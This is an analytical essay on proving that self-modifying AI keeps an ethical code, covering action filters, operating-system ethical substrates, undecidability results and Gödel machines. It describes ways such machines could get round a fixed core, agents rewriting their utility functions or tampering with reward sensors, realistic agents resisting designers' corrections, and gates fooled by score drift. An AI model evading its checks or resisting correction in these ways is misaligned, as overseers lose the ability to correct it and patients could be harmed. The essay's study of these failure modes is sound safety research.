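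Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni's *Reflection and Introspection for Humanized Intelligent Agents* describes constraints on behaviour over time that the agent checks at a chosen frequency, each with an optional repair. A dispenser might have the constraint "no more than four doses per calendar day", with a check every ten minutes and the repair "lock the drug drawer". The repair may also replace a faulty part of the program. But if the machine gives a fifth dose one minute after a check, the next check detects it nine minutes later, and locking the drawer can't undo the dose. A metarule on the action itself would have prevented the fifth dose.

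The weak point is the definition of "ethical". Costantini's sample metarule allows an action if it is ethical in the present context, and she lets designers either define the word beforehand or have the agent learn it from examples. She sees an advantage in learning, since the agent could then refuse a built-in action that turns out to be wrong in the circumstances. However, if the agent learns the definition, the check changes along with what it is supposed to check. A proof about the metarules then establishes only that the agent follows its current definition of "ethical".

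### A core that nothing else can rewrite

To let the planning code change freely, designers can separate it from a small part that stays the same. The simplest fixed core is an action filter:

```
a = planner(situation)
if permitted(a): do(a)
else: do nothing
```

As with the linen cart, the machine never performs an action that fails the test, because only the second line moves it. The proof assumes nothing about the planner, so it covers every planner anyone could install, and the engineers don't need induction over the planner's changes.

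The proof assumes that the planner cannot alter the filter or reach the motors by another path. Computers can enforce this with memory isolation. The operating system's kernel gives the planner and the filter separate regions of memory, and the hardware blocks the planner from writing outside its own region. The kernel gives only the filter access to the motor controls. A verified kernel such as seL4 is valuable because a kernel bug could let the planner bypass the filter.

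A filter protects prohibitions much better than duties. If the planner changes so that it never proposes giving Ana her painkiller, the filter has nothing to block and she stays in pain. The machine still meets the 2006 condition on permissible actions, but no longer meets the one on obligatory actions. The ethical layer in Bremner and colleagues' humanoid robot could generate its own tasks as well as block actions. But a core that carries out duties must contain some planning code, and that code cannot improve with the rest.

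In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argued for putting the core as deep in the machine as possible. They imagine a hospital company in 2084 that buys an "empathy module" for the robots that care for its dying patients. One patient is a historian with three months to live and a six-year-old daughter who will end up on the streets. His robot sees a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the empathy module concludes that this is the right thing to do.

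Their remedy is an "ethical substrate" in the operating system, between all higher-level software and the robot's sensors and motors. It has to approve every action, and ideally every installation, removal or update of a module. If the ethical software ran on top of the operating system instead, someone who stole a military robot could delete it.

They also worked through a small version of the hospital case in standard deontic logic. Each module declares what it knows and what it considers obligatory, optional and forbidden. The empathy module declares that the robot ought to take care of the patient's needs. An information-gathering module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way of earning any. The robot itself knows that:

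- taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money;
- to give money, it must have money;
- to have money, it must either sell drugs or do something legal;
- selling drugs is illegal, and it must not do anything illegal.

Each module passes when the robot checks it separately, but together the modules imply that the robot ought to do something forbidden. An ordinary theorem prover found this contradiction. A gate therefore has to examine the whole successor, because two individually harmless edits may cause harm when combined.

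The contradiction in this example depends on the fact that one patient needed money. If the hospital had installed the empathy module before the robot learned this, the module would have passed the check. A new fact can therefore invalidate an earlier approval even when the modules stay the same, which is a good reason for the substrate to keep checking actions after installation.

It also matters whether the declarations are true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work in any way, even by throwing darts at a wall, as long as it comes with a logical description, and the theorem prover reads only that description. The system they were building in 2015 did not yet meet their requirement, because it used its ethical reasoning only when it classified a situation as ethically charged.

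### Machine code that rewrites itself

Proofs about self-modifying programs are possible, although most verification methods assume that the instructions in memory never change. In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped this assumption and verified many small programs that modify themselves or generate new code as they run. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Coq. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes a later tool that automatically derives memory-safety properties of such programs. Its developers proved the tool correct and ran it on several of the 2007 examples.

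In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), Myreen went on to verify a larger program, a just-in-time compiler for a tiny language with eight instructions. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into the processor's own instructions while the program is running, and then runs the translation. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Here the invariant is, roughly, that the machine code in memory is a correct translation of the original program and that the processor has reached the matching place in that code. Myreen proved that each step preserves the invariant, so by induction every completed run is correct.

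One version of the compiler translates each part of a program only when the program needs it. The generated code can call the compiler, which may then alter the code that called it. For this version, Myreen had to add two conditions to the invariant: that the code generator is still in memory, and that its record of past translations is accurate. The proof about Ana's robot needs the same kind of addition, because its induction works only if every version of the robot's code still contains the gate. Myreen's proof scripts for the on-demand compiler ran to 2,550 lines, about twice the 1,231 for the version that translates everything at the start.

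Myreen also dealt with a hazard that Cai and colleagues had left out. A processor keeps copies of instructions it has recently read, so it may still run an old instruction after the program has overwritten it in memory. A robot could correct a dangerous dose in its code and still give the old dose. The proof therefore has to cover these copies as well as the code in memory.

In *Smocq*, Buzzetti (2026) notes that few methods exist for proving self-modifying code safe, although security-critical software relies on such code, for example to repair programs without stopping them. He presents a new method, with a detailed proof for a toy program and a sketch for a realistic repair tool.

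The successes answer the suspicion, but they help less with a machine that redesigns itself. A person can list every kind of change Myreen's compiler will make, because it always translates the same instruction in the same way, but nobody can do this for an AI that invents its own improvements.

### Ways around the core

Even if no program can write to the filter's memory, changes elsewhere can defeat it. Suppose the filter lets Ana's robot give a drug only if the statement "prescribed" is true, and other software reads the hospital's records to decide whether it is true. The robot rewrites that software to make it faster, but the new version also counts prescriptions that a doctor has cancelled. The filter and its proof are unchanged, but "prescribed" now means "prescribed at some time", so the robot gives Ana a drug that her doctor stopped last week.

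The meaning of a word can shift even when every change is an improvement. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its model of the world becomes more accurate but may no longer contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the goal may refer to something that is not in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

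He proposes translating between the two models. The program matches the states of the new model with those of the old one so that each model predicts the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. In his test, an agent's model shows a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The new model has five positions. The best match found in ten runs from random starting points paired the old right-hand end with the new one, so the agent's goal still referred to the right-hand end.

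The translation worked less well for the middle of the corridor. The program matched the new middle position with the old second and third positions, at a probability of about 0.50 each. This did no harm because the goal concerned only the end. But suppose the code had forbidden the agent to stand in the second position, where it would block a fire door. After the translation, the middle position would be about half forbidden, and a filter that gives only yes or no could not classify it. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

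Designers could put the definitions, the perception software and the world model into the core, where they cannot change. The terms in the filter would then keep their meaning, but the machine could never improve its perception or correct a mistake in its model of the ward.

A filter also controls only the actions that pass through it. Ana's robot might ask a porter to give her the drug, or write a program for another computer that tells a second robot to do it. The filter would process both actions as sending a message. Whether the message is harmful depends on what the porter or the other program does next, so the filter would have to predict the behaviour of people and unfamiliar software. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also mentions physical routes to self-modification: a humanoid robot could plug itself into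 a terminal and patch its own code, and a Mars rover could damage its computer by driving into a rock. Neither change goes through a gate that checks proposed edits.

### Changing the core itself

Everything so far has left the ethical code alone. If the machine can edit that too, it becomes unclear what the gate should check. Take a dispenser whose gate compares each new version of the program with the current specification. The machine wants to give six doses a day, and proposes two edits:

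1. Change the specification from count ≤ 4 to count ≤ 6. The program still stops at four doses, so it meets the new specification and the gate accepts the edit.
2. Change the limit in the program from 4 to 6. The program meets the current specification, which now allows six doses, so the gate accepts this edit as well.

Every version met its own specification, yet the patient can still get a fifth dose. The gate could prevent this by accepting a new specification only if it implies the old one. The machine could then tighten the limit to three but never loosen it. That is safe, but if the hospital had set the limit too low, the mistake would remain. The alternative is to let people change the specification and give the machine no way to do so.

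Changing the gate's logic raises a further difficulty, because a consistent logic cannot in general prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Replacing the gate's program is easier. The theorem prover Milawa has replaced its own proof checker, proving each new version sound before relying on it.

Most designs avoid the problem by leaving something fixed. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, points out that the Gödel machine keeps the background it uses to prove that a rewrite is beneficial, while systems that judge their rewrites by tests keep the tests. If the machine could also change its standard of judgement, it would need another standard to judge that change. The designer must either keep adding standards forever or keep one fixed.

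### Whether an agent would keep its goals

A machine with good goals might protect them without a gate, depending on what kind of agent it is. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Yudkowsky's example of the murder pill rests on the same idea. Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

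In their model, the agent has a utility function that scores every history between 0 and 1. At each step it chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent adds up its expected future scores, with later ones counting for less. The three kinds of agent differ in how they calculate this sum.

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and scores 1 for each win. It wins 60% of its games, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so its expected total is 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 6. Then it discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

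A *hedonistic* agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then. After the command, every game scores 1 whatever happens on the board, so the total is 10, the maximum. Everitt and colleagues proved that rewriting its utility function this way is always optimal for such an agent. After that, its only remaining incentive may be to stay switched on.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves. Its sum comes to 6 whether or not it types the command, so it has no preference between the two and may ruin itself by accident.

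A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how its future self will play. That future self would accept any result. If it played at random and won one game in ten, the total would be 1, so the agent leaves the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. Their proof, like the one for the gate, is by induction over the changes, but here the agent's own choices keep out the bad changes.

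The theorem requires strong assumptions about the agent, namely that it chooses perfectly and knows which of its actions would modify it. The result also covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess player might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

A symbolic machine that only follows rules need not be realistic in this sense. Ana's robot has a rule against giving drugs without a prescription, but it could delete that rule without breaking it, because editing code does not involve giving anyone a drug. Unless another rule covers edits, the robot is as indifferent to them as the ignorant agent. The designers cannot rely on the ethical code to block edits to itself, so they have to supply the gate.

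Goal preservation can also do harm. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specify the original utility function wrongly and later want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. When the designers of the smart home that would not evacuate found their mistake, they could change the model. A realistic agent with the same values would have judged the correction by those values and tried to prevent it.

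## What no automatic checker can decide

No gate can correctly decide, for every proposed program, whether it obeys the ethical code. The proof takes only a few lines, but some people have drawn much larger conclusions from it, including that nobody can ever prove a powerful AI safe and that lasting safety is provable only for a machine that has stopped changing.

### Harm that waits for another program

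In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Suppose such an algorithm, H, did exist. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

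The same argument applies to the painkiller dispenser, whose specification allows at most four doses a day. Take any program T and any input I, and write:

```
run T on input I, with no access to the pump
dispense five doses
```

If program T stops on input I, the dispenser program reaches its last line and gives a fifth dose, which breaks the specification. If T runs forever, the dispenser program never reaches that line and nobody gets a fifth dose. A checker that judged every dispenser program correctly could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input, and Turing proved that no program can decide this.

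Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program does and some programs have it while others lack it. To prove this, suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. Then the program "run T on I, then behave like G" has the property exactly if T stops on I, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide whether T stops. (If the idle program has the property, choose a G that lacks it.) "Never harms a patient" is such a property, once somebody has defined harm exactly.

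Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that always finishes and is right about every program. The gate that reads the rules of Ana's robot always finishes and never accepts a bad set of rules, but it rejects some good ones. A checker that runs the two-line program above will catch the fifth dose if it comes, but will wait forever if T never stops. A model checker can be right about every program with finitely many states. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe, as with the original dispenser.

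### Friendly AI and the engineer's switch

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought in 2006 that he could prove something stronger. His subject was "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably treats humans well, and he sketched a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a blog post from 2016, the sketch "wasn't solid". A reader's comment under the post outlines the argument. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem supposedly rules that out. (Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.)

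The same reader pointed out that one could assume the AI's power and prove only "if this AI is powerful, it is safe". The dispenser is a simple example, because the proof that it gives at most four doses holds however clever the software that presses its button is. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more cautious verdict from someone in the debate who still suspected that nobody could prove friendliness for arbitrarily powerful AIs, but granted that the question "remains open".

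In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned the halting problem into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch, with its complete source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software would ever send a train into workers on a closed track, and must release her otherwise. One choice is clearly right, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. Yet whatever program the robot runs, there is some switch software for which it decides wrongly or never decides.

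The case remains undecidable even if the engineer promises that her software always answers quickly. Suppose the software reads a signal of length n, simulates the first n steps of some program T, and sends the train towards the workers if T has stopped by then. It answers quickly on every signal, but it is dangerous on some signal if and only if T eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide for every T whether it does.

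Englert and colleagues worried that a government could use their theorem to excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a provably unavoidable exception. That would be a poor excuse, since nobody has to deploy software that has not been proved safe. Englert and colleagues would prefer a ban on such weapons. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend requiring makers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof. The railway could likewise refuse any switch software that comes without a proof. This would protect the workers, but the robot still could not always tell whether an engineer without a proof was guilty.

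### The dispute over containment

Newspapers covered the argument when *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. To contain that AI, people would need a control program that allows an action only if it will not harm anyone. The two-line dispenser program is a version of the paper's proof. In the original, the last line is an instruction called HarmHumans, and the conclusion is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it harms people.

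That theorem covers all programs together, so it does not by itself apply to any particular AI. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore also assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and concluded that strict containment is impossible. They also thought formal verification could not help, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, and a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not do its job under such restrictions. At best, they argued, people could make the error rate very small.

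In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. They argued that engineers want to know about the particular programs they have written, not about arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The extra assumption need not hold either, because designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs but could still outperform people at everything they routinely do. A person could also carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people choose what to calculate for a reason.

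The reply could have gone further, because even an AI that runs arbitrary programs can be provably safe in some respects. Suppose the hospital lets nurses install any software they like on the dispenser, and this software may press the button. Only the original lines control the pump, and they still give a dose only when count is below 4. The machine can now run any program, and no algorithm can decide in general which programs will stop, but the proof that nobody gets a fifth dose still holds. Checkers fail on the two-line program because its harmful instruction comes straight after an arbitrary computation, with no test in between.

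Many harms are much harder to test for than a fifth dose, but that is because harm is hard to define and predict, not because of the halting problem. CSER also granted that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

To show how hard individual cases can be, Alfonseca and colleagues discussed busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. These programs run on Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. At the time, about 40 machines with only five internal states had not been proved either to stop or to run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state machine and checked the result with the proof assistant Coq. People can therefore often settle cases that no general procedure covers. Engineers also write their programs deliberately instead of picking them at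 random, so they usually know why a program should work, which gives them a start on the proof.

### Building from parts that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accepted that no algorithm can decide for every AI whether it is safe, and concluded that designers should build safe ones from the start. The designers begin with a finite set of parts they have proved safe and operations they have proved to preserve safety. Any system they build from these is also safe, and there are infinitely many such systems.

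The proposal also relies on a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If the AI always halts, designers can add a filter that runs the AI, passes its output to the judge, and substitutes an output known to be acceptable if the judge rejects it. This filter resembles the action filter in a fixed core. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, and acknowledge that writing one is the main difficulty in practice.

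The AI has to halt because the judge cannot evaluate an output that never arrives. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always ends, since it consists of a fixed number of simple operations. But an agent that calls the network repeatedly until a task is finished may never stop. One proposed solution is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another is an accumulating penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent halts, but the penalty does so only if someone also proves that the agent chooses by reward minus penalty. A hospital would also have to check what the final state does to patients, because stopping a ventilator could kill someone.

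Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that deciding whether a system halts also makes its other properties decidable. The railway software that simulates T always halts, yet no algorithm can decide for every T whether the software is dangerous. The claim does hold if inputs have a fixed length, because a checker can try all 2^L values of an L-bit input. At a billion values a second, checking every 80-bit input would take about 38 million years. Melo and colleagues accept that a decidable question may be intractable, and that a machine that always halts may still be misaligned.

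Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises another objection. He grants that a checker can decide by exhaustive search whether any one finite machine is safe. But a machine that modifies itself may become a different finite machine, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. This result, too, is about arbitrary statements, and it doesn't rule out proving a particular one. The limit of four doses has one short proof that covers every dispenser with the original guard on its pump, however much memory the rest of the machine has.

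### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

A self-modifying AI may propose a successor that contains a copy of the gate that will judge it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues use this to prove that no gate can reach a verdict on every proposal and be both sound and complete. A sound and complete gate would accept every improvement and nothing else. They score a program 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is an improvement if q has the higher score.

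Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q is:

```
run the gate on the proposal "replace p with q"
if the gate accepts: output 0
if the gate rejects: output 1
```

For any gate, a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that there is a program q that can run the gate on q's own text. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Moser and colleagues also formalised their proof in Lean.

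The construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour and can take at least two comparable values. It also works for a gate that checks a specification. Let q be a dispenser program that gives five doses if the gate accepts it and at most four if the gate rejects it. Accepting q lets a dangerous program through, and rejecting q turns away a safe one. A hospital would clearly prefer the second mistake.

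Finding a single improvement in a list of proposals is an easier task for the gate, but it is also impossible in general, even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the list contains one special candidate and otherwise only copies of p. The special candidate runs the gate's search itself. If the search selects the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise the candidate outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

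### Random, hidden and human gates

The theorem also rules out some gates that flip coins, even if a candidate cannot predict their verdicts. It applies to any such gate that always finishes and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds on every proposal. If the gate flips ten coins, there are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. An ordinary program can run the gate on each sequence and give the verdict that comes up more often. This program would always be right and use no coins, so it is the kind of gate that the theorem rules out. The same simulation works for any number of coins, even if the number depends on how earlier coins fall.

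Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but that candidate still exists, so the gate is still not both sound and complete. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time, because a machine that proposes thousands of changes and sees which ones the gate accepts can learn to predict the gate's decisions. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help either, because each state of its memory amounts to a fixed gate with its own bad candidate.

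The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because the gate is then no longer just an algorithm. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. But their theorem does not show whether people would judge the candidates any better.

### What a gate that demands proofs will miss

A gate can require a formal proof that each change is an improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the logic it uses is sound, the gate will approve only real improvements, but it will also miss infinitely many of them.

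To see why, let q be a program that immediately outputs 1. Replacing p with q is then an improvement if and only if p never outputs 1. Suppose every such improvement had a proof. Then anyone could find out whether p ever outputs 1 by running p while checking all possible proofs one by one. Eventually, either p would output 1 or a proof that it never does would turn up. But p could be the program "run T on I, then output 1", so this method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Some improvements therefore have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were only finitely many, an engineer could add them to the logic as axioms and the same contradiction would follow.

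This limit may restrict a real machine very little, because the machine can choose how to write its successor. If T never stops, the two-line dispenser program is safe, but there may be no proof of that. Deleting the line that dispenses five doses would then leave the program's behaviour unchanged and make its safety trivial to prove.

### What time limits restore, and what they hide

Practical gates usually limit how long a test may take. Suppose a gate tests at most a hundred proposals, each generated within a time limit, and counts only output from the first million steps towards the score. It can then run every proposal for a million steps, always compute this limited score correctly, and pick a proposal with a higher score if there is one.

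The candidate that calls the gate is now harmless because it runs out of time and scores 0. To get the verdict, it would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than a million steps because the gate itself runs candidates for that long. The limits can vary between proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

However, a higher limited score does not guarantee a better program. In an example based on a construction by Moser and colleagues, a program has six tasks. The test counts only correct answers that arrive within the time limit, while the true score also counts late ones.

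| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow answer and makes another slow answer wrong. The gate accepts all three updates because each one raises the measured score, but the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. A nursing robot, for example, might answer slowly when it reads a patient's full allergy record and wrongly when it skips the record.

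The loss in this example occurs even though nobody is trying to cheat the gate and no program refers to itself. A test with a longer time limit would reveal it, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the machine adapted to the test schedule.

A gate that proves code meets a specification avoids this problem for whatever the specification covers. Ana's robot cannot drift into giving drugs without a prescription, because its gate checks that rule itself rather than a score that correlates with it. But the robot could still get steadily worse at relieving her pain, which the specification doesn't cover.

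### Whether a safe machine has to stop changing

Gumbau Mezquita draws the most sweeping conclusion from Rice's theorem. He argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which in his terms means a narrow AI and not a general one. His model has an update rule that turns every program into its successor. A program keeps its status if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status, given three conditions:

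- The successor's behaviour depends only on what the present program does, not on how its code is written.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.
- A program that runs forever without any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

Under these conditions, whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour. The idle program keeps its status and the safe program with the unsafe successor does not, so Rice's theorem applies. This part of the argument is correct.

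Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts his next inference, that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even if it is told that the program is safe now, unless the program's behaviour has stopped changing. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the update rule turns every program into one that gives no answer to any input except possibly 0, so no successor is safe. An algorithm that is told the present program is safe can therefore always answer correctly that the successor will be unsafe. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program was safe before the update.

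The conclusion is also wrong because some changing systems can be certified, even though no algorithm can judge all of them. Suppose a dispenser rewrites its planning software every night but cannot change its core, which consists of the code that guards the pump and the code that carries out the rewriting. Each version displays its own version number on the screen, so no two versions behave alike and the machine never stops changing. An engineer can still prove before switching it on, by induction over the versions, that none of them will ever give a fifth dose.

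This does not contradict the theorem, because the dispenser does not meet its conditions. Among dispensers with this core, no safe version has an unsafe successor. The condition about behaviour is also an odd fit for self-modification, because two machines that edit their own code may behave the same today but develop quite differently if their code differs.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes can fall outside his theorem, though it loses some capacity for self-improvement. He calls a system "general" only if its self-modification has no such restriction. By that definition, his dichotomy is close to a truism, since a machine that may turn into any program may turn into a dangerous one. The dispenser's planner can compute anything that a computer can, and the core only prevents it from rewriting the guard. Rice's theorem does not determine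 how much capability a more ambitious machine would lose by having a fixed core, which is a serious question.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, also from 2026, makes a related argument from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That may well be true of most of what such an AI does, but we can still know that the dispenser's pump will not deliver a fifth dose, even if nobody can predict when the planner will request the next one.

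Some verifiers test a program on finitely many inputs and pass it if all its answers are correct. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for any such verifier, some sequence of programs will pass at every stage but always misbehave on an input just outside the test. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But he also claims that any verifier that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a program's behaviour, which overlooks verifiers that read the code. For example, the proof about the dispenser takes a few lines and covers every possible sequence of button presses.

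He uses the same claim to argue against having one AI supervise another. In his view, a supervisor has to be at least as powerful as the AI it supervises, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But a simple checker is enough to supervise a machine that has to supply proofs. *Provably safe systems* therefore proposes letting AI write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, which people can verify once and then leave alone. The regress returns only if the machine is also allowed to replace the checker or its logic.

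## Accepting a change only after a proof, or after tests

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its program, including the proof checker that judges rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Nobody has run a complete one. The systems now named after it test their changes instead of proving them, and their guarantees are weaker.

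### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts that run side by side. The solver does the machine's ordinary work, such as looking after patients, by any method the designers like, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the whole program. It works like this:

1. The designers choose a utility function, which scores the machine's future. Typically this is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. Time spent on computing counts as a cost.
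2. They write axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever people know about the surroundings, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the machine's own initial program. A program can contain its own description without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.
3. The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which may write a rewrite together with a proof. They can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording a value just read from memory, so no invalid step can get in.
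4. The search succeeds when a proof ends in the target theorem, u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t). Not switching means keeping the present program and searching on.
5. The machine waits until time t, which allows for the time that checking takes, and then hands control to the rewrite. This may replace the solver, the proof searcher and the axioms.

Suppose a nursing robot has 1,000 hours of service left and earns 10 points an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 12 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. It can also prove that another 100 hours of searching would find a rewrite that earns 15 points an hour. Switching now would yield 12,000 points, while continuing to search would yield 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500, so the target theorem is false and the robot does not switch. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, switching would yield 100 × 12 + 900 × 15 = 14,700,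 and the robot would switch.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. If the utility function is formal and the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for any alternative its proof searcher would produce later. The proof is short because the option of not switching already includes all those alternatives. The utility of a rewrite also includes the effects of every further rewrite it leads to, so a single proof covers the whole sequence. "Globally optimal" is a strong name, since the theorem does not count better rewrites that the searcher would never find.

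Consistency is also too weak a condition for a hospital, because the axioms have to be true for the theorem to hold in the real ward. The axiom "a nurse always answers within a minute" contradicts no other axiom, but it is false, and a robot might use it to prove that it can stop watching patients at night.

### Where an ethical code would go

Schmidhuber's machine has no separate place for an ethical code, so designers would have to put one into the utility function or the condition for switching. If they put it into a utility function that sums rewards, enough reward can outweigh breaking a rule. Suppose Ana's robot gets 1 point for each hour without pain and loses 1,000 points for each dose without a prescription. A rewrite that adds 2,000 painless hours and one forbidden dose gains 1,000 points, so the robot makes the rewrite.

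Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, including one that scores a program by its worst possible future instead of its expected one. This can turn a penalty for forbidden doses into a prohibition. Suppose every future that contains a forbidden dose scores −1, and every other future scores 0 or more. The present program's worst case is at least −1, and the target theorem requires the rewrite to do strictly better, so the rewrite's worst case must be above −1. Therefore, no future the axioms allow after the switch contains a forbidden dose.

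Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which switches to a rewrite if it is at least as good as the current program. The argument fails for this version, because a program that might give a forbidden dose could replace another that might do so. In both versions the initial solver runs without any proof, so the designers still have to verify it themselves.

The machine preserves whatever utility function it is given, because it may change the function only after proving that the change is useful according to the present one. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus function that promises huge rewards. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model keeps its goals for the same reason. But if the hospital had written J*, the code under which both robots harm their patients, the machine would keep that too and look for more efficient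 ways to carry it out.

Some of Schmidhuber's examples show how much the utility function would have to cover. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware out of the physical resources around it. If the utility function gives those resources no value, the machine has no reason to leave them for people. In an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher because running it would waste time.

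The rewards arrive as input data. One sample axiom adds 3 to the total whenever two input bits are both 1. If those bits are meant to show that Ana is comfortable, and the robot can prove that tampering with her sensor sets both to 1 more often, then tampering scores higher under the target theorem.

### Why nobody has run a complete one

In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, discussed his work on an implementation. Reasoning software is usually designed on the assumption that its data won't change while it reasons, but a program that inspects itself while running changes what it is inspecting. Steunebrink considered this technical problem solved. His system, Sleight, divides the machine's work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them. On an ordinary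 desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances a second to inspect or change itself.

Steunebrink was still writing a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, in a form that a program inside Sleight could use. He did not know how well a theorem prover could prove things about a running program that contains it. He also saw a possible obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a logic can prove about its own proofs.

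The initial proof search is extremely slow as well. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each program a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If there are 100 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 100^20, or 10^40. Schmidhuber proved that the search is as fast as the best method up to a constant factor, but for this program the factor is around 10^40. The machine could later speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the slow one. Designers could start with a modern AI prover instead, which would help a great deal.

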